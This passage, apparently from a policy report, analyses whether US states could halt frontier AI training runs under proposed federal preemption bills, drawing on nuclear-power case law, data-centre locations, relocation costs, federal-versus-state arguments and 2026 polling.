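The June draft clearly protected action C, an attorney general's suit for an injunction against an unsafe training run. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the draft would not preempt laws of general applicability or "common law remedies", and public nuisance is both. A developer could still have objected that an injunction against training specifically regulates development, but it would have been arguing against an explicit exception.

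Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act mentions only "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements" that do not target AI developers. The more natural reading is that nuisance law is still a generally applicable law and that a centuries-old duty is not a "new" obligation. However, a developer could argue that the sponsors dropped common-law remedies on purpose.

The order the state requested could matter more. An order to stop a run until OpenAI had isolated its test environment would not fall within any of the three covered subjects. But Florida's request would forbid new models without approval from an independent third party, which resembles the pre-training approval that section 9 bars states from requiring. Florida would argue that it was enforcing a general consumer law, and OpenAI would argue that the resulting order plainly targeted an AI developer.

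A savings clause also does not remove every conflict. The statute in the airbag case had one for common-law claims, but the Court still blocked the suit. The FRONTIER Act's clause begins "Nothing in this section", so by its terms it does not protect a state from a conflict with section 8.

Suits over training in other states could face another limit. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont residents sued a paper mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain for polluting the lake. The federal Clean Water Act preserved state nuisance law, but the Supreme Court let the plaintiffs use only New York's, because a mill with a federal permit should not have to satisfy every neighbouring state. On that reasoning, Florida could not apply its own nuisance law to a training run in Texas. The comparison is imperfect, because the FRONTIER Act does not require a permit for training.

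### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a state stopping a technology whose safety the federal government already regulates. In 1976, California banned new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The ban survived in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) only because the state's motive was economic.

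The Court held that Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government but left states their traditional power to decide whether a plant was needed and what it should cost. California argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down or face unpredictable costs. A legislative committee had described the problem similarly, and the justices accepted that explanation without looking for another motive. They also rejected the argument that California's ban frustrated Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power, because Congress had not meant to promote it regardless of the consequences.

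Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, went further. He thought a state could refuse new nuclear plants even for safety reasons, because federal rules on how to build a reactor safely do not require anyone to build one. A state could defend a flat ban on AI training with the same argument, but only those two justices accepted it.

Later courts have not always accepted a state's stated reason. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let its legislature close the Vermont Yankee reactor by withholding approval. The legislators had cited reasons such as cost, but the judges concluded from the record that the legislators were really worried about radiation.

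The Supreme Court limited inquiries into a state's motives in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit argued that Virginia had banned mining because of radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, both of which federal law regulates. The Court ruled for Virginia by 6 to 3, declining to examine its motive for banning an activity that federal law did not regulate. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, added that judges who look for hidden motives might strike down a law in one state and uphold an identical one in another. The three dissenters thought a state could not use a mining ban to control the safety of processing and storage.

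Congress has not taken over the field of training safety, so for now a state can say it is stopping a training run to prevent a catastrophe without risking preemption on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would probably not change this, because it lists three preempted subjects and does not license training runs, whereas federal law requires a licence for every commercial nuclear reactor.

If Congress did take over the whole field, a state could not legally halt training for safety reasons. Action A would be very hard to defend, since a ban above a compute threshold has no obvious purpose except safety. Action D, refusing to let a company build a data centre, would be much easier to defend. Under *Virginia Uranium*, a court should not ask why the state refused, as long as Congress had left decisions about where to build data centres to the states. The refusal would be easier still to defend if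 officials relied on grid strain, as Texas did.

Action C would probably lose its most important remedy, an injunction that tells a developer when it can train. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a state jury to award punitive damages over plutonium contamination at a nuclear fuel plant, even though federal law controlled the plant's safety. But an injunction would look much more like state safety regulation than an award of damages after an accident does.

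### Trahan's rewrite and the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible House vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

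This would turn a ceiling on the listed subjects into a federal floor. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork under weaker state laws, while California or New York could still demand more than federal law does. A training ban is about as stringent as a law can be, so it should survive. The final wording will still matter, because judges may struggle to rank a state law that is stricter on audits but allows more time to report incidents. Even with a floor, a state law could conflict with section 8 unless Congress said otherwise.

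| Proposal | A: training ban | B: shutdown capability | C: suit for an injunction | D: refusal of permit or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025; removed by the Senate | Blocked for ten years, unless a violation is a crime | Same as A | Probably stands under general law | Stands on ordinary grounds such as noise |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Blocked for training; may stand for models on sale | Probably stands; general laws and common-law remedies saved | Stands, unless it works as a rule on training |
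| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), July 2026 | Flat ban probably stands; ban with an approval route blocked | Capability stands; published plans and audits blocked | Probably stands, but perhaps not an order requiring outside approval | Stands, unless the permit depends on safety disclosures or audits |
| Trahan's rewrite, as reported in November 2026 | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands | Stands |

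The November elections made Congress less likely to preempt state AI laws. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so from January their leaders can block a vote on any preemption bill. The outgoing Congress has until 3 January to pass one, but Republicans would still need Democratic votes in the Senate. If H.R. 9925 does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

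The elections did not guarantee that Congress will enact a federal floor. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Trump could then veto the bill, since he called in his order for a uniform national standard that overrides conflicting state laws. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes. Trump might sign a floor if it came with something he wanted, such as faster permits for data centres, but the most likely result for the next two years is no preemption statute.

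States would then keep their current powers. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Iowa, Kansas and Texas. Those three states are already suing OpenAI, and the incoming attorneys general can decide whether to press for limits on its future models.

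## What one state's halt would achieve, and who should decide

No state hosts most of the computers that train frontier models. Texas has more large AI data centres than any other state, but probably only about a sixth of the capacity on the best public list, and most of the companies that direct the training are in California. A halt in one state would therefore delay one or two developers while their rivals continued training.

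### Where the computers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, listed 99 AI data centres at the end of November 2026. Their computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The five largest sites account for 28 per cent of that power, and each is in a different state.

| Site | State | Power for computing | Share of listed power | Computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips |
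|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 7.9% | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 6.6% | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW | 5.2% | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 MW | 4.3% | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW | 4.1% | 769,000 |

Epoch counts 15 sites in Texas, compared with seven each in Ohio and Virginia. If the 14 Texas sites other than Abilene average about 120 megawatts each, as sites outside the top five do, Texas has roughly 2.5 gigawatts, or 16 per cent of the total. That figure is rough because Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 per cent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The list also leaves out many smaller sites. Epoch's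 *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that it covered 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March.

Virginia has the largest share of US data centre capacity of all kinds, at 24 per cent compared with 15 per cent for Texas, according to figures from the research firm DCByte in TechRepublic's *Why Texas is Dominating as a Site for AI Factories*. But much of Virginia's capacity runs ordinary websites and business software, so switching it off would disrupt the internet more than AI training.

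Current construction will spread the largest sites across even more states. Epoch expects Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to be the largest in 2028, at 2,263 MW, followed by sites in Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Capacity in Texas will also grow. Epoch AI (2026) projects 1,400 MW by late 2028 at a site in Shackelford County, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects another 857 MW at a site that had no computing power online in July.

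OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, though the state is not among the five with the most listed sites. If the courts let a California order bind OpenAI outside the state, that order could stop more training than a Texas order to close the Abilene site, because it would also apply to OpenAI's runs in Texas and New Mexico.

### Moving the run to another state

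If Texas stopped a training run at Abilene, OpenAI could copy the checkpoint out of the state the same day, since even a 100-terabyte file would take a little over two hours on a 100-gigabit connection. Finding enough chips elsewhere would be harder, and how much harder would depend on the size of the run.

Abilene has about 20 times the computing power of the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, so it could finish that cluster's 58-day run of 10^26 operations in under three days. A run that small could probably move to part of another site, but almost no other site could take a run that needs all of Abilene, because the only listed site with more computing power belongs to a rival. If Microsoft let OpenAI use all of Fairwater Atlanta, a run with 29 days left at Abilene would take about 38 days to finish there.

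AI companies sometimes rent data centres to rivals. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older Memphis site, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. But chips are not interchangeable. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, and to use them, OpenAI's engineers would have to adapt software they wrote for the Nvidia chips at Abilene. Data centres also typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, but the unused capacity is scattered over dozens of sites and owners, and some of it is time set aside for maintenance.

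Building a replacement data center takes far too long to let a halted training run resume there. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), land clearing at the Abilene site began in May 2024, the first building was running 16 months later, and the last two probably opened in November 2026. Oracle owns the site's chips, which account for most of its estimated $31.2 billion cost. Depending on the contract, OpenAI might have to keep paying Oracle during a halt while renting chips elsewhere.

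A state that halts training for long would still lose future construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene while building at other sites. *Every data center we're tracking*, an anonymous tracker, describes xAI's December 2025 purchase of a third Memphis-area site, just over the state line in Mississippi, as a way around disputes about air and water in Memphis. The tracker is weak evidence of xAI's motive, but the purchase shows how short a move can be. The next place may also object. The village of Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI also planned a site, voted to ban future data centres.

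### Moving abroad, or complying to keep customers

Leaving the country is harder. Most of the large sites Epoch tracks are in the United States, and the federal government controls exports of the most advanced chips. Malaysia has two of the larger foreign sites, but a sudden move to Southeast Asia by an American developer would attract scrutiny. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms from the region on its trade blacklist. A developer that moved only its chips would still be subject to an order against the company itself.

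A state with many customers has another kind of leverage because it can ban sales of models trained without certain safeguards. California, New York and Illinois together have just over a fifth of the country's people. They have more leverage than their population alone would give them, because a bank with offices in all fifty states does not want a model that its New York staff cannot use.

That leverage works much better for getting safeguards than for stopping a training run. A developer might accept three weeks of outside testing to keep a fifth of its American market, but it would hardly abandon a model it could still sell to the other four-fifths.

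### What happened when companies threatened to leave

The closest case is Tesla's dispute with a California county in May 2020. Elon Musk threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the state after a county health order kept its Fremont factory closed. He reopened the factory in defiance of the order, and the county soon reached an agreement with Tesla. The company found it much easier to move its legal address than its engineers. It moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but it kept the factory and in 2023 opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

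In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan, the state's attorney general let a revised restructuring go ahead, and the company stayed. It was still in San Francisco when the same attorney general sued it in November 2026.

Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and some people have guessed that Colorado's 2024 AI law was one of the reasons, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). The move is weak evidence that state AI laws drive away frontier developers, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect and Palantir doesn't train frontier models. Florida would also be a strange choice for a frontier developer seeking to avoid state restrictions, since the state's attorney general has requested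 a stop to OpenAI's new models.

SB 53 has not visibly driven the industry out of California either. In the law's first year, AI-related investment in the state made up about 90 per cent of all US venture capital, according to the Los Angeles Times. But none of these cases involved a training halt, and a company that tolerates a disclosure law might well leave a state that stops its most valuable project.

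### The case for deciding in Washington

Supporters of federal control base their case on the national market. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports two of their arguments from a discussion in May 2026. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation" when the industry's global competitiveness was at stake. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, added that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" to preempt state laws, because they keep diverging.

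National security is a stronger argument for federal control over halting training runs than for federal control over paperwork. If a state stops an American run, China has no obligation to stop one in return, but a President can at least try to negotiate a mutual limit. The federal government also knows more about some of the dangers. Judging whether a model's instructions for a biological weapon would work may require classified information, which a state attorney general's office normally can't see.

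The other main argument is that one state's halt would burden people in the other forty-nine, who had no vote on it. If a federal official ordered the halt instead, their members of Congress could at least question that official.

All this makes a good case for a federal halt power, but it only weakly supports removing state power before the federal power exists. At present, a federal expert who found a training run dangerous would have no statutory authority to order it stopped for that reason.

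### The case for the states

Supporters of state power answer that Congress has had years to pass a frontier AI law and has not done so. States have acted, and Lau and colleagues expect that they may keep moving faster than Congress, now that Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments.

States can also learn from each other. New York copied most of California's law and shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. Justice Brandeis made the classic case for this in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Disclosure laws meet that condition well, but training halts meet it poorly. If Texas halts a run by mistake, the whole country waits for the model, and if it wrongly lets a dangerous run continue, the resulting model may spread beyond the state.

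A federal floor would keep stronger state protections in place, as Trahan's reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would. The practical advantage is that a state could still act if the federal regulator were slow, captured by the industry, or serving a President who opposes slowing AI development. But a state could also stop a training run that the federal regulator had correctly approved.

### Who pays for a halt

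A halt benefits people everywhere, but much of its cost falls on the state where the developer works. Suppose that stopping a run would avoid $90 billion of expected harm across the country and cost $20 billion, all of it in California. The country would gain $70 billion on net. California, with a ninth of the country's people, would receive $10 billion in benefits and pay the full $20 billion, so a governor who considered only Californians would let the run continue. On this view, single states will rarely order a halt, even when they should.

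The opposite problem arises in states with few AI companies. Florida has about 7 per cent of the country's people. If a halt avoided $10 billion of harm nationwide and cost Californians $20 billion, Florida would gain about $0.7 billion at almost no cost to itself, even though the country as a whole would lose.

The 2026 lawsuits fit this pattern. Florida and eight other states, none of them home to a leading developer, want to restrict the models OpenAI may develop. California has the most detailed evidence of danger but also the most to lose, and it asked only for safer practices. It did sue, however, so local costs do not rule out all action.

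Leaving the decision to the federal government reduces the problem but does not remove it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and most of the largest AI data centres, so it too would bear most of the burden of a halt that protects everyone.

### Whether the laws form a patchwork

The word "patchwork" usually covers state laws on hiring, deepfakes, privacy and many other subjects. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws that impose safety duties specifically on frontier developers, and only California's was in force as of 1 December 2026. The three laws are so similar that a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty: New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline, New York's registration and, from 2028, Illinois's audit.

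Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the three laws. If together they required 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, complying would cost $10 million a year. That is at most 2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to face most of the duties, and about 0.03 per cent of what Abilene cost. The patchwork claim is therefore weak for current frontier laws, though more states may add incompatible rules.

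The case against letting each state decide is much stronger for halts than for disclosure rules. Complying with the strictest disclosure rule requires some extra paperwork, whereas complying with the strictest halt means stopping the training run. If each of fifty states had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a given run, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the most alarmed of many actors decides for everyone because any one of them can impose the decision.

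In practice, far fewer than fifty states could stop a particular training run. These would probably be the state with the developer's headquarters, the state with the chips and perhaps one with a large market. With three states, the same calculation gives 6 per cent. A sensible division might let those states order a short emergency stop, which does limited damage if it is mistaken, and let the federal government decide on anything longer.

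### What voters want

Polls in 2026 found broad support for more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more, including 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans, while 12 per cent wanted less. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI, so the poll does not show a clear preference for either federal or state regulation.

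Other polls asked directly about federal action. In July, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reported that 80 per cent favoured a new federal agency to "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", set best practices and enforce regulation. In October, 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard and Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Neither result means that voters want to abolish state laws, because a person can want a federal agency and also want California to keep SB 53.

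The exact wording of survey questions matters for halts too. The Maryland survey found that 78 per cent wanted new AI programs to pass a government test, but the question was about programs that make "critical decisions", such as those on insurance claims and hiring. Colorado Politics reported the local results as support for testing new AI programs in general, which sounds much closer to government approval of frontier models than the survey question did.

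In an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. About eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But in a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does. A month's halt to one dangerous training run fits those answers better than a permanent ban on large runs.
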